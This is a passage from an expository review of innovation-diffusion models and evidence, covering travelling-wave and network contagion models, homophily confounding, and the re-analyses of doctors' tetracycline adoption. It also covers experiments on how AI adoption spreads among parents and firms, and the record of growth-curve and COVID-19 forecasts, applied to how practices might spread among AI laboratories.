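Here k is the rate of imitation and D is the amount of exploration. With r = k/2, the minimum speed 2√(rD) becomes √(2Dk), so continued progress needs both. Exploration keeps someone slightly ahead, and the whole population moves up as others copy them. Without it, the share of actors above any given level still follows a logistic curve, but progress stops once everyone has the best idea that existed at the start.

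The equation predicts a steady gap between leaders and followers. The width of the front is proportional to √(D/k), and the time the front takes to pass any level is proportional to 1/k. Suppose k is 4 a year and D is 50 squared points a year on some scale of capability. The population then advances 20 points a year, the top tenth stays at least 44 points above the bottom tenth, and the share of actors who have reached a given level takes 2.2 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Quadrupling exploration (D) doubles both the speed and the gap but leaves the delay at 2.2 years. Doubling imitation (k) instead raises the speed to 28 points a year, narrows the gap to 31 points and halves the delay.

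A forecaster can check this against the measured gap between open and closed models. The gap is better measured as a delay in months because capability has no natural unit. A gap that is constant on one scale may widen on another, and on a test scored out of 100 it has to shrink as the leaders approach full marks. Changing the scale does not change the date on which anyone reaches a given level. In the model, if the leaders speed up and the delay stays constant, the cause is more exploration, whereas a shorter delay means faster imitation.

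Baek and colleagues tested the shape of the curve but did not test the gap. Their curve fitted the cumulative number of publications on the diffusion of innovations from 1940 to 1996 with about half the squared error of a logistic curve. They used all the points to fit it, so this was not an out-of-sample test. The adoption curve for hybrid corn in Iowa was skewed in the opposite direction from their prediction, and they attributed this to farmers' early resistance.

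They also fitted broadband use in 27 European countries from 2002 to 2010 and concluded that imitation rates varied little, so differences in national innovativeness must come from exploration. The data support this only weakly. Their estimates of k include 0.90 for Belgium and 2.03 for Ireland, both with small errors, and they did not measure exploration directly.

The model's most doubtful assumption for AI is that an actor at the back can copy the leader in one step. A small developer may lack the computing power or engineers to reproduce a frontier AI system even if it knows how the system was built. In Hashemi and colleagues' model, actors move along the line at one of two speeds, and slow ones switch to the fast speed on their own or by imitating nearby fast ones. An actor that switches late keeps pace from then on but never makes up the lost distance. If imitation also stops working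 over long distances, followers can drop out of the front, and the average gap keeps growing.

With about twenty frontier laboratories, the smooth equation also overstates the speed. Its front depends on a leading edge where the predicted share of actors soon falls below one in twenty, which would be a fraction of a laboratory and so cannot occur in reality. Progress then depends on a few discoveries at unpredictable times, so a delay that varies from year to year would not by itself rule out the model.

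### Jumps, hubs and effective distance

A smooth wave forms only when most contacts are over short distances. Geographers have long described a different pattern, hierarchical diffusion, in which an innovation jumps between major cities and reaches the villages around them later. Air travel has made such jumps common for disease. *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena* (Brockmann and Helbing, 2013) observes that reaction-diffusion models were useful for the Black Death but cannot describe the scattered outbreaks of modern epidemics. In the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, distance from Mexico explained only 4% of the variation in arrival dates across 140 countries.

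They recovered a wave by changing the definition of distance. If P is the share of travellers leaving airport A who fly to airport B, the effective distance from A to B is:

d = 1 − ln P

If half of an airport's departing travellers fly to a given destination, the effective distance to it is 1.7. If one in a hundred do, it is 5.6. The formula uses a logarithm because probabilities multiply along a route while distances add. For airports without a direct flight, the effective distance is the length of the shortest route through other airports. Effective distance also depends on direction. If a small airport sends 80% of its passengers to a hub, the distance to the hub is 1.2, but if the hub sends only 0.1% of its passengers back, the return distance is 7.9. An outbreak in a remote town therefore tends to reach the hub sooner than an outbreak at the hub reaches the town.

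Brockmann and Helbing simulated an epidemic starting in Hong Kong and spreading through 4,069 airports, with an SIR model at each one. Effective distance explained 97% of the variation in arrival times, compared with 34% for distance in kilometres. Arrival time was effective distance divided by a constant speed, so the order of arrival could be predicted before anyone knew how infectious the disease was. The method could also locate an outbreak's origin, because the outbreak looked like a set of circles only when effective distance was measured from the true origin. For H1N1, it correctly identified Mexico for most of the period they examined.

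Jamieson-Lane and Blasius (2020), in *Calculation of Epidemic Arrival Time Distributions using Branching processes*, later found much weaker results for real epidemics. They used flight data supplied by Brockmann but could not reproduce the original close fits. Methods of this kind explained about 55% of the variation in arrival dates for H1N1 and less than 30% for the 2003 SARS epidemic. South Korea is close to China by air and should have had SARS early, but its first reported case came 160 days after the first reports in China, compared with 54 days for the United States. Jamieson-Lane and Blasius could not identify the cause of the discrepancy. For H1N1, effective distance still predicted arrival dates far better than distance in kilometres.

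Part of the problem is chance. Jamieson-Lane and Blasius calculate that when an outbreak starts from a single case and travel is rare, the standard deviation of the arrival time is about 1.8 divided by the growth rate. For a disease growing at 0.5 a day, that is under four days. For a practice that starts with one organisation and doubles its adopters once a year, the same formula gives a standard deviation of 2.6 years, even if the forecaster knows every link and rate exactly. They also find that predictions get worse when each location has only a few people to infect, as a hospital ward does. This is relevant to frontier laboratories, which are also a small population.

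Spread depends on the structure of the whole network. *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (2016) reports that counting only the shortest route considerably overestimates arrival times, because an infection can arrive by any route. It also notes that travel networks tend to have a few hubs with very many connections, which can remove the epidemic threshold. A disease too weak to spread between people with average numbers of contacts can persist by passing through hubs, whose many contacts make them likely to catch it and pass it on. The result about hubs applies to simple contagion. If a hub adopts a practice only after a fixed share of its contacts have, it could slow the practice's spread.

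Effective distance suits the spread of AI techniques through hiring better than their spread through publication. An engineer who leaves one laboratory joins only one other, much as a passenger takes one flight, so a researcher could calculate P from job changes. A published paper or a set of downloadable weights reaches everyone at once, so it cannot sensibly be divided into shares that add up to one. A technique that spreads through hiring should therefore reach laboratories in order of effective distance, while a published technique should show little order, apart from differences in how quickly developers can use it.

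### Linked technologies, booms and busts

In the models above, each innovation spreads through a network of people or places. *Toward a new AI winter?*, by Sabin Roman and Francesco Bertolotti, uses a network of technologies instead. Progress in one raises the ceiling of those linked to it, as better chips make larger AI models possible. With Y for demand, S for supply, I for investment and K for the ceiling on demand, the equations for technology i are:

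dSᵢ/dt = bIᵢ − δSᵢ

dYᵢ/dt = rYᵢ(1 − Yᵢ/Kᵢ) − αSᵢYᵢ

dIᵢ/dt = αSᵢYᵢ − cIᵢ

dKᵢ/dt = σ max(0, Σ(Yⱼ − Yᵢ))

Investment creates supply, which decays at rate δ. Demand grows logistically towards its ceiling, and supply uses it up at a rate set by α. Each sale attracts more investment, which otherwise fades at rate c. The sum in the last line runs over the linked technologies j. A ceiling never falls, and it rises only while those technologies are ahead on balance, at a speed set by σ.

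Roman and Bertolotti first ran the model without supply and investment, using ten technologies with about five links each. Technologies with fast growth and slow-rising ceilings stagnated earlier, and at a lower level, than those with slow growth and fast-rising ceilings. This follows from the last equation, in which ceilings rise only while some technologies lead others. Fast growth makes all the technologies level off sooner, which leaves less time for their ceilings to rise.

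Supply and investment produce the booms. For a single technology with a fixed ceiling of 100, the outcome depends on α. Below 0.001, investment is too low to sustain any supply. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles down. Above that, it cycles. High demand attracts investment, supply overshoots and uses up the demand, investment falls, and demand recovers. Links between technologies make cycles easier to start. In the simulations with α at 0.001, the network was steady when σ was 0.001 but had irregular booms and busts when σ was 0.005. Rising ceilings let demand recover faster after each bust, which makes the next boom larger, until demand collapses. Two runs whose starting demand differed by only 0.01 soon diverged, so even a correct version of the model could not forecast the date of a crash far ahead. Networks with a few highly connected technologies became unstable at lower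 values of α and σ.

Roman and Bertolotti compared these patterns by eye with three sets of data. Microprocessor clock speeds levelled off, but transistor counts kept rising as manufacturers put more cores on each chip, which resembles a linked technology raising the limit on growth. Large language models so far show only the growth phase. The data closest to the boom-and-bust pattern cover 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens, which are digital certificates of ownership, between 2017 and 2021. Roman and Bertolotti chose parameters to illustrate typical behaviour without calibrating them to any of these markets, and they describe the model as "not predictive in a temporal sense".

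Resemblance is a weak test because the model can produce steady growth, a plateau, regular cycles or chaos, depending on its settings, and almost any market would resemble one of these. The language-model data are especially uninformative, since every growth model in this field has a rising phase. Kandler and Steele's *Innovation Diffusion in Time and Space* finds the same problem in simpler models. A stronger test of the AI-winter model would estimate α and σ from investment and sales in several industries, predict which industries should be unstable, and check whether those are the ones that crash.

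## Experiments and re-analyses: is adoption contagious?

Epidemic, threshold and network models all assume that adopters influence one another. Researchers usually support this assumption by showing that people linked to adopters are more likely to adopt, and that linked people adopt at about the same time. Both patterns can also appear without any influence.

### Why linked people adopt together

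One reason is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and whose weight changes because of their injuries. Someone who knew only about the friendship and the weights might conclude that weight gain is contagious. Another reason is that linked people tend to share an environment. The sociologist Max Weber pointed out that people who all put up umbrellas at the start of a shower are reacting to the rain, not to each other. Similarly, two AI companies in the same city could adopt the same practice because of a new law or a large customer's security requirements.

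Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine that Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Ian may have copied Joey. Or they may have become friends through a love of roller coasters, which comes from the same taste for danger that makes them jump. Or the bridge may be collapsing, so that jumping is safer than staying. Anyone who wants to intervene needs to know which explanation is right, because restraining Joey helps Ian only if Ian copies him.

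Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data generally cannot separate these explanations if an unmeasured trait affects both who is friends with whom and how people behave. Joey's jump is evidence of his taste for danger. Because similar people become friends, Joey's taste is evidence of Ian's, and Ian's taste affects whether he jumps. Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's even if Joey has no influence on Ian.

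A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of all managers are enthusiasts who have an 80% chance of adopting a new tool, while the other half have a 20% chance. Nine in ten friendships are between managers of the same type. In each pair, one friend decides this year and the other decides next year, ignoring the first friend's choice. Among the managers who decide second, 64% of those whose friend adopted will adopt, compared with 36% of those whose friend declined. This gap arises only because friends tend to be the same type, so a larger sample would measure it more precisely but not remove it.

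To solve the problem, researchers have to measure either every part of the hidden trait that affects behaviour or every part that affects friendship. They cannot use statistics to check whether they have done so, and have to rely on knowledge of the subject. Controlling for people's past behaviour or other measured traits is not enough, and neither is assuming that all the relationships are linear.

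Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, who argued that obesity spreads between friends, tried to address this problem by looking at one-sided friendships. If Ann names Beth as a friend but Beth does not name Ann, influence should run mainly from Beth to Ann, whereas a new fast-food restaurant should affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network without any influence and still found the asymmetry, which can arise when people named as friends differ systematically from others in the hidden trait.

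The opposite mistake is also possible, because contagion can make an irrelevant trait look like a cause of adoption. If laboratories copied a practice mainly from others in the same country, nationality could predict adoption even if no difference between the countries affected it.

### Doctors and tetracycline

The best-known evidence of contagion among professionals comes from *Medical Innovation* (1966) by James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel. They studied how doctors in four small Illinois cities took up tetracycline, an antibiotic that Lederle launched in November 1953. Interviewers asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues with whom they discussed medical practice and up to three whose advice they sought. Prescription records showed when each of 125 general practitioners began using the drug. *Medical Innovation* concluded that doctors had influenced one another. Sociologists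 tested new theories of contagion on the same data for decades.

Some of those tests weakened the original conclusion. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, found that contagion was not the dominant factor. He did find some contagion between doctors in equivalent positions in the network, who might compete for status, but not between doctors who talked to each other. Two other re-analyses found effects that were statistically insignificant or depended on the choice of model. None of these re-analyses accounted for the drug companies' marketing.

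*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) first reconstructs the market for tetracycline. Lederle's budget paid for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week, and its salesmen visited widely. Doctors also had little reason to wait for a colleague's opinion, because tetracycline resembled antibiotics they already prescribed, had fewer side effects and showed results quickly. In the original survey, 57% of the doctors said a salesman first interested them in the drug, and 7% said a colleague did. Colleagues mattered more at the end of the decision, when 28% of doctors named them as the final source of information, compared with 5% for salesmen.

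Van den Bulte and Lilien then counted advertising pages in three medical magazines and assumed the effect of past advertising faded by a quarter each month. For 121 doctors over 17 months, they estimated how the chance of adopting depended on a doctor's characteristics, colleagues who had already adopted, and advertising. They measured exposure to colleagues in four ways. The table shows the odds of adoption at full exposure divided by the odds at no exposure, so 1.0 means no effect.

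| Measure of exposure | Advertising left out | Advertising included |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion and advice ties | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| The same, as Burt measured it | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Equivalent network position | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| The same, as Burt measured it | 2.2 | 1.0 |

All four effects were significant at the 10% level or better in models that omitted advertising, but none was significant once advertising was included. A model that left out colleagues fitted about as well as the models that included them.

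The contagion effect vanished because advertising and the number of adopters had risen together. The advertising measure was the same for every doctor in a given month, so it absorbed most of the change over time. The remaining comparison was between doctors in the same month, and those with more adopting colleagues were not significantly more likely to adopt. But this method would also hide contagion that reached all the doctors in a town at once, such as talk at a hospital meeting. Van den Bulte and Lilien also acknowledge that advertising may have made doctors aware of the drug and colleagues may then have persuaded them. In that case, their model could miss a moderate effect of colleagues.

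A later analysis of the tetracycline data, with a separate baseline for each city and month, rejected the marketing explanation and found that the network did contribute to adoption. Because there were so few doctors and the possible causes are so closely correlated, whether the network appears to matter depends on the model. The data are therefore weak evidence for contagion, but they don't rule it out.

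Studies of newer drugs have found effects from both contagion and marketing. In *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, Iyengar and colleagues (2011), including Van den Bulte, found contagion after controlling for marketing. Its strength depended partly on how much the earlier adopters prescribed the drug. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* found that sales efforts and nearby doctors both influenced adoption in Manhattan, with contagion adding about 11% to the effect of marketing.

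Organisations can also imitate one another and respond to an outside push. *Modeling Diffusion of Many Innovations via Multilevel Diffusion Curves* examined when radio stations began playing 534 pop singles. Stations usually imitated one another, which produced an S-curve. Payola, the practice of paying stations to play a song, produced a curve that rose fastest at the start and then slowed, like a Bass curve without imitation. The researchers checked this against songs with documented payola. Without such records, inferring the cause from the curve's shape is riskier, because falling prices can also produce an S-curve.

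### Matching users of a messaging network

Larger data sets let researchers compare people who are alike in many respects. *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) analyzes 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger after the company launched a mobile service, Yahoo! Go, in July 2007. In the raw data, adoption seemed to spread like an epidemic. After about five months, the share of adopters among an adopter's contacts was five times as high as among a non-adopter's. Friends were also two to six times as likely to adopt within two days of each other as they would have been with randomly shuffled adoption dates.

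Aral and colleagues used 46 measures of each user, including age, location, phone use and the kinds of pages the user read, to estimate the user's probability of having a friend who had adopted. They then matched users who had such a friend with users who were equally likely to have one but did not, and compared how many in each group adopted.

In the first two weeks, users with at least one adopting friend were nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, but only about three times as likely as matched users. For users with four or more adopting friends, comparing them with random users gave an estimate seven times as large as comparing them with matched users. Aral and colleagues describe the overall error as 300 to 700%. Homophily explained just over half of adoption by users with an adopting friend, so influence explained at most 49.8%.

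The error was largest soon after launch, because the earliest adopters resembled their adopting friends most. This is a problem for studies of AI, since most available data come from the early years. Random comparison also made each additional adopting friend seem more influential than the last, which looks like complex contagion. After matching, each additional friend had as much influence as the last, or less. The apparent reinforcement arose because larger groups of adopting friends were more alike.

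The 49.8% is an upper limit because matching can only remove similarities that the 46 measures capture, directly or indirectly. Shalizi and Thomas note that some hidden homophily may remain in the part the study attributes to influence. Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020) later found support for this in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, where they used machine learning to infer people's preferences from their earlier adoptions. Matching on those preferences reduced the estimated influence of peers significantly more than matching on observable characteristics or on the earlier adoptions themselves.

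Yahoo! Go was no more useful to people whose friends had it, so the result may understate influence for products that work better when colleagues share them, which might include an AI tool that a whole team uses to edit the same code. The study also had millions of individuals from which to draw matches. The epidemic-type model of firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland has the same problem of similarity but far fewer comparable cases, and a frontier laboratory may have no good match.

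Some researchers try to identify the mechanism from the pattern of adoption around each person. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* classifies adoptions as spontaneous, simple or complex. In simulated data, information about one adopter and their contacts was usually enough to tell the three apart, though accuracy varied. The method has no category for homophily, so it could misclassify real adoptions that result from it.

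### Randomly assigned contacts

Assigning people's contacts at random removes homophily. Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies". The behaviour studied was joining a health forum that nobody outside the experiment could find. When someone joined, their buddies received an email inviting them to join. Participants could not contact each other directly or change their buddies.

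Centola ran six trials, each with two networks of the same size, between 98 and 144 people. One network was clustered, meaning that a person's buddies shared buddies with each other, and the other had random ties. Each spread started from one randomly chosen position and ran for three weeks. On average, 53.8% of people adopted the behaviour in the clustered networks and 38.3% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks.

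People were significantly more likely to join after a second invitation than after one. A third invitation had a smaller effect, and further ones had no significant effect, though few people received that many. Members with more buddies in the forum were also more likely to return. According to MIT News, 15% of those with one buddy came back, compared with more than 30% of those with two and more than 40% of those with three.

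This experiment is strong evidence that contacts can cause adoption and that clustering can help, but it is weaker evidence for a strict threshold. Each spread started from a single source, so the first people to join must have done so after one invitation. Every additional invitation also came from a different person, so the experiment cannot show whether people responded to a second example or just to a second reminder.

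The result is consistent with the finding by Eckles and colleagues that random ties speed up spread when people occasionally adopt below the threshold. Under their condition, random ties would speed up spread in a group of 128 people only if the chance of such adoption were well above 9%. The required chance is far lower in a large population, so the advantage that Centola found in small groups might not hold at a larger scale.

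### Experiments on AI adoption

Experiments on AI have mostly varied what people believe about others' use, without changing who their contacts are. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager. Each parent gave four answers, one each for 20, 40, 60 and 80% of other teenagers in their state using AI. One participant in a hundred received a real prize, determined by comparing their answer for the percentage closest to the actual rate of use with a random sum of money. Parents whose answer was higher than the sum got the subscription, and the others got the money, so it was in their interest to answer honestly.

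In the main experiment, with 993 American parents, willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers. It rose by more than 60% as that use went from 20 to 80%. Half of the parents also read about a trial in which students who had used AI for a semester scored nearly 20% lower in mathematics once they had to work without it. Reading this made them more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills and raised the share who preferred that no student be allowed to use AI from 44 to 57%, but it barely changed what they would pay.

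Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a rat race, in which parents buy AI so that their child does not fall behind, even if they would prefer that nobody had it. Alternatively, parents may treat widespread use as a sign of quality. To test this, the researchers told some parents that 40% of teenagers used AI and others that 80% did. The two groups' product ratings and support for a ban did not differ significantly, which favours the rat-race explanation.

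The 60% figure may be too high because parents saw all four situations on the same screen and could easily notice what the researchers were varying. Bursztyn and colleagues reply that support for a ban did not change with the share of users, as it might have if parents were giving the answers they thought researchers wanted. Only about half of the participants passed a comprehension question and continued the survey, so the result may not apply to parents in general.

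Several trials have tested similar ideas on firms. In late 2025, for *Innovation without borders*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues asked 3,316 firms in twelve European Union countries what share of similar firms had invested in AI. On average, the firms guessed 14 percentage points too low for their own country and 7 too low for Germany, France and Italy. The researchers then gave a random half of the firms the correct figures. Those firms planned to put 10.1% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.3% for the others.

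When a firm raised its estimate of the share of domestic competitors that would invest by one point, its own planned AI share rose by 0.57 points, while beliefs about foreign firms had no significant effect. Treated firms received the domestic and foreign figures together, so the two effects can be separated only because some firms had been more wrong about one figure than the other. Baumann and colleagues suggest that firms may fear domestic rivals more, or may learn more from companies that operate under similar conditions. The effect was stronger in less concentrated markets, which points towards competition. If firms respond mainly to domestic competitors, a wave of AI investment would slow at national borders even if news crossed them freely.

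An earlier trial found no such effect for AI. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) told half of about 3,000 Italian firms the true rate of AI and robotics use among their competitors, which firms had underestimated by about 25 percentage points. The information raised the share that planned to adopt robots by 6.7 points but had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI, although the researchers could not rule out a modest one. The results may differ because the Italian trial asked whether firms would adopt AI at all, while the European one asked how much they would spend. News about competitors could lead a firm that already uses AI to invest more in it, which a question about adoption would miss.

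For robotics, a one-point rise in the share of competitors that a firm expected to adopt raised its own planned adoption by 0.70 points. If all firms reacted this way and their expectations were correct, an outside push that initially raised adoption by one point would eventually raise it by about 3.4 points, because each round of imitation would add 0.70 times as much as the previous one. This is a rough calculation from stated plans. It does not work for the European trial, which relates the share of firms investing to a different quantity, the share of a firm's own budget.

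Fewer studies have checked what firms later did. Menkhoff gave randomly chosen German firms information about AI's productivity gains and its use in their industry, and followed them over time. A year later, treated firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the survey respondent had high decision authority. Because the treatments covered both productivity and competitors, this result does not isolate imitation. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a trial with 515 startups, firms that learned how others had reorganised around AI found 44% more uses for it. This shows that examples help firms find uses for AI, whether or not competition pushes them to adopt it.

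Evidence from inside workplaces is weaker. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, tested whether workers used it more when a larger share of their coworkers had a licence. All three estimates were positive, but only one was statistically significant. The share depended on how each firm had distributed its licences, so even that estimate could reflect differences between teams rather than influence from coworkers.

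### From individuals and firms to laboratories

These experiments make it plausible that AI laboratories influence each other, but they do not show how strongly. The trials on firms worked largely by correcting mistaken beliefs about competitors. Laboratories read each other's papers, test each other's products and hire each other's staff, so they probably have fewer mistaken beliefs about each other. Telling a laboratory that its main rival has published a safety framework would have little effect if the laboratory already knew.

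Competition may also speed the spread of capabilities while slowing the spread of some safety practices. Parents paid more for AI as more teenagers used it because they feared their own child would fall behind. The same fear would lead a laboratory to copy a training technique that makes models more capable. But if a safety test delays releases by a month, that fear is a reason to wait until rivals adopt it. Like the parents who bought AI while favouring a ban, a laboratory could support a rule requiring everyone to run the test and still decline to adopt it first. A practice that adds little expense or delay and that customers or regulators value might spread much more easily, so a single imitation rate for all safety practices would probably be wrong.

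There are also too few laboratories for an experiment like the European one. Suppose researchers gave information to ten of twenty laboratories, and five of the other ten adopted a practice without it. All ten informed laboratories would have to adopt the practice for a standard exact test to find a significant difference at the 5% level. The informed laboratories might also pass the information on to the others, which would make the comparison unreliable.

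The problems that Shalizi and Thomas describe are severe in observational evidence about leading AI laboratories. These laboratories share investors, former colleagues and suppliers, and face common shocks such as deadlines for publishing safety frameworks. If two companies publish similar policies a month apart, one may have copied the other, or both may have hired people with the same views or been meeting the same deadline.

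The most informative events would be those that change one laboratory's behaviour for reasons that do not affect the others. For example, a new owner might make one company drop a test, or a customer might require one company to start it. If rivals then changed course, particularly those that knew about the decision, influence would be a more likely explanation than similarity. Shalizi and Thomas also describe a design that adds a comparison person who is just as similar but has no influence. For laboratories, this could mean comparing how a company's behaviour relates to a rival's published policy with how it relates to a policy the company could not have seen, from an equally similar rival.

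## Scored forecasts: what an early curve can predict

Forecasters could use a fitted curve to predict adoption without knowing whether adopters copy one another, as long as they could infer the rest of the curve from its early part. They can rarely infer the ceiling, the level at which adoption stops growing. Suppose 1% of firms use each of two AI tools, and adoption of both follows a logistic curve with r = 1 a year, but one tool will level off at 20% of firms and the other at 80%.

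| Years since start | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 52.2% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 79.7% |

After a year, the tools differ in use by less than 0.2 percentage points, although one eventually reaches four times the use of the other. A survey of 1,000 firms could not tell them apart, because its standard error at this level of use is about 0.5 points. Even a forecaster who knew the starting point and r exactly would need to survey about 40,000 firms for the difference to reach two standard errors.

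The ceiling barely affects growth while few firms have adopted, because the factor 1 − A/K stays close to one for both tools. The curves don't separate clearly until the third year, when the tool with the lower ceiling has reached about half of it.

Forecasters usually have to estimate r from the same data, which makes the problem worse because fast growth towards a low ceiling initially looks almost the same as slightly slower growth towards a high one. For example, a curve with a 20% ceiling and r = 1.13 stays within 0.2 percentage points of the 80% curve for the first two years.

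### Bias in Bass estimates

Fitted Bass curves also tend to err in a particular direction. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, examined a recurring pattern in published studies. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last observation, and the estimated imitation rate q tended to fall as researchers added later data.

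They refitted the model to twelve innovations, adding later observations each time. When observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% and p by about 15%, while q fell by about 10%. They then fitted the Bass model to data simulated from the Bass model itself. The estimates drifted by about the same amounts, so the drift can occur even if the model is correct. It happens because a few noisy observations aren't enough to estimate p, q and the ceiling precisely at the same time. In conditions typical of marketing, the method could underestimate the ceiling and p by 20% and overestimate q by 30%.

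These errors can be hard to notice. In a market of 100 million people with the average p and q, all three together would produce estimates of 80 million for the ceiling, 0.024 for p and 0.49 for q. The forecast would put peak adoption at 10.9 million people a year after 5.8 years, compared with a true peak of 11.1 million after 6.2 years. A forecaster could therefore predict the peak well, as Bass did for household products, and still underestimate the eventual number of adopters by 20 million.

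The bias also exaggerates imitation. In this example, the share of adoptions that the model attributes to outside influence falls from 21% to 15%. A Bass curve fitted to the first few years of AI use is likely to overstate imitation in the same way, and homophily and falling prices add to the error.

More elaborate models don't solve the problem. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to the model, the estimates for six innovations drifted more. A forecaster also can't simply raise every estimated ceiling by a fifth, because early data can't show how long the late tail of adoption will be. *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates* found that the drift reverses if this tail is longer than the Bass model allows. The estimated ceiling then falls as data accumulate, and q rises.

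Better methods of fitting the curve can help, but only up to a point. Langrené and colleagues cite research in which a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising sets of parameters, outperformed other methods when only sales before the peak were available. Such a search is less likely to miss the best-fitting curve. But if ceilings of 20% and 80% fit the data almost equally well, the best fit is weak evidence of which ceiling is right.

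### Simple curves and naive baselines

Simple curves have forecast well in comparisons on past data. In *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam tested 17 models on 25 series of telephone use from 15 countries. They fitted each model to 20 years of data and scored it on the following 10 or 11. The simple logistic did well. So did the Gompertz curve, an S-curve that rises fastest before it is halfway to its ceiling, and a local logistic, which starts each forecast from the latest observation.

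All three significantly outperformed more complicated models, including the flexible logistic. Bewley and Fiebig (1988) introduced that model in *A flexible logistic growth model with applications in telecommunications*. Its fourth parameter lets the steepest point fall anywhere below the ceiling. They acknowledged that extra parameters always improve the fit to the data used to estimate them, but the added flexibility did not improve forecasts of the telephone data that Meade and Islam held back.

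The choice between simple curves still affects the predicted ceiling. A logistic curve is steepest at 50% of its ceiling and a Gompertz curve at 37%. If growth in AI use peaked when 30% of firms had adopted, the ceiling would be 60% on a logistic curve and 82% on a Gompertz curve. Seeing the steepest point therefore narrows the range of possible ceilings but doesn't determine which is right. In *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam compared 29 models on simulated data and found it easier to identify a group of plausible models than the best one.

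Meade and Islam (2001), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, concluded from the wider literature that no model is best for every innovation and that simpler ones tend to forecast better. They also found that forecasts using a fixed ceiling estimated from the data are hard to beat. This is consistent with the evidence of bias, because a forecast with a ceiling 20% too low can still beat one that relies on bad predictions of future prices or incomes.

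It is less clear whether diffusion models forecast better than methods that ignore diffusion. Gottardi and Scarso (1994), in *Diffusion models in forecasting*, wrote that the value of diffusion models relative to other techniques was not yet well established. *Principles for Examining Predictive Validity* (Collopy, Adya and Armstrong, 1994) revisited a study of American spending on information systems, which had concluded that diffusion models adjusted for price would forecast better than a straight line. In an out-of-sample test, the price adjustment helped, but simple trend extrapolations were more accurate than the diffusion models.

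A reply, *Modeling vs. Forecasting*, argued that the diffusion models were meant to explain spending, so a forecasting contest was the wrong way to judge them. It added that the straight line did worse even by the critics' own criteria. The point about explanation is fair, but the original study had also claimed forecasting accuracy, which needed testing. One spending series is too little to show which method is better in general.

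### The record of epidemic forecasts

Epidemiologists have scored their forecasts on a much larger scale. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) created with a university laboratory in April 2020, collected forecasts before the outcomes were known. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

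Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on weekly deaths over 79 weeks. Their baseline assumed each coming week would bring as many deaths as the last. The score penalised forecasts for wide intervals and for outcomes that fell outside them. Eighteen models beat the baseline. The best, an ensemble that combined the forecasts of all eligible models, had 39% less error than the baseline. It gave the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to beat the baseline in every location.

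The best individual models included some that represented how the disease spreads and others that mostly extrapolated trends, so a forecast could be accurate without modeling transmission.

Accuracy fell quickly as the forecast horizon lengthened. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times the error at one week. The baseline, which assumed no change, also became less accurate, and more models beat it at four weeks than at one. A forecast could therefore be less accurate at a longer horizon and still be more useful than assuming no change.

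The models did worst when trends were changing fast. They generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, which follow infections with a longer delay. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found that only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. During the growth phases of three waves, 95% prediction intervals contained the outcome less than half the time. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the intervals in most places, even one week ahead.

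Forecasting was difficult partly because people change their behaviour. The basic SIR model keeps the transmission rate constant, but people may see fewer friends when deaths rise and more when they fall, and governments change the rules. Only 7 of the 28 models of deaths and 3 of the 26 models of cases assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. Including such changes did not guarantee accuracy, and it requires the modeller to predict how people will react. Of the three case models that included them, only one beat the baseline both nationally and at state level.

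A forecast can change behaviour, as Cramer and colleagues point out. A warning of a surge may keep people at home and prevent some of the predicted deaths. In AI, a forecast could make the predicted outcome either more or less likely. European firms planned to spend more on AI after learning how many competitors had invested, so a forecast of rapid adoption could help bring that adoption about. A forecast that a dangerous capability will soon be openly available might persuade a developer to delay releasing it.

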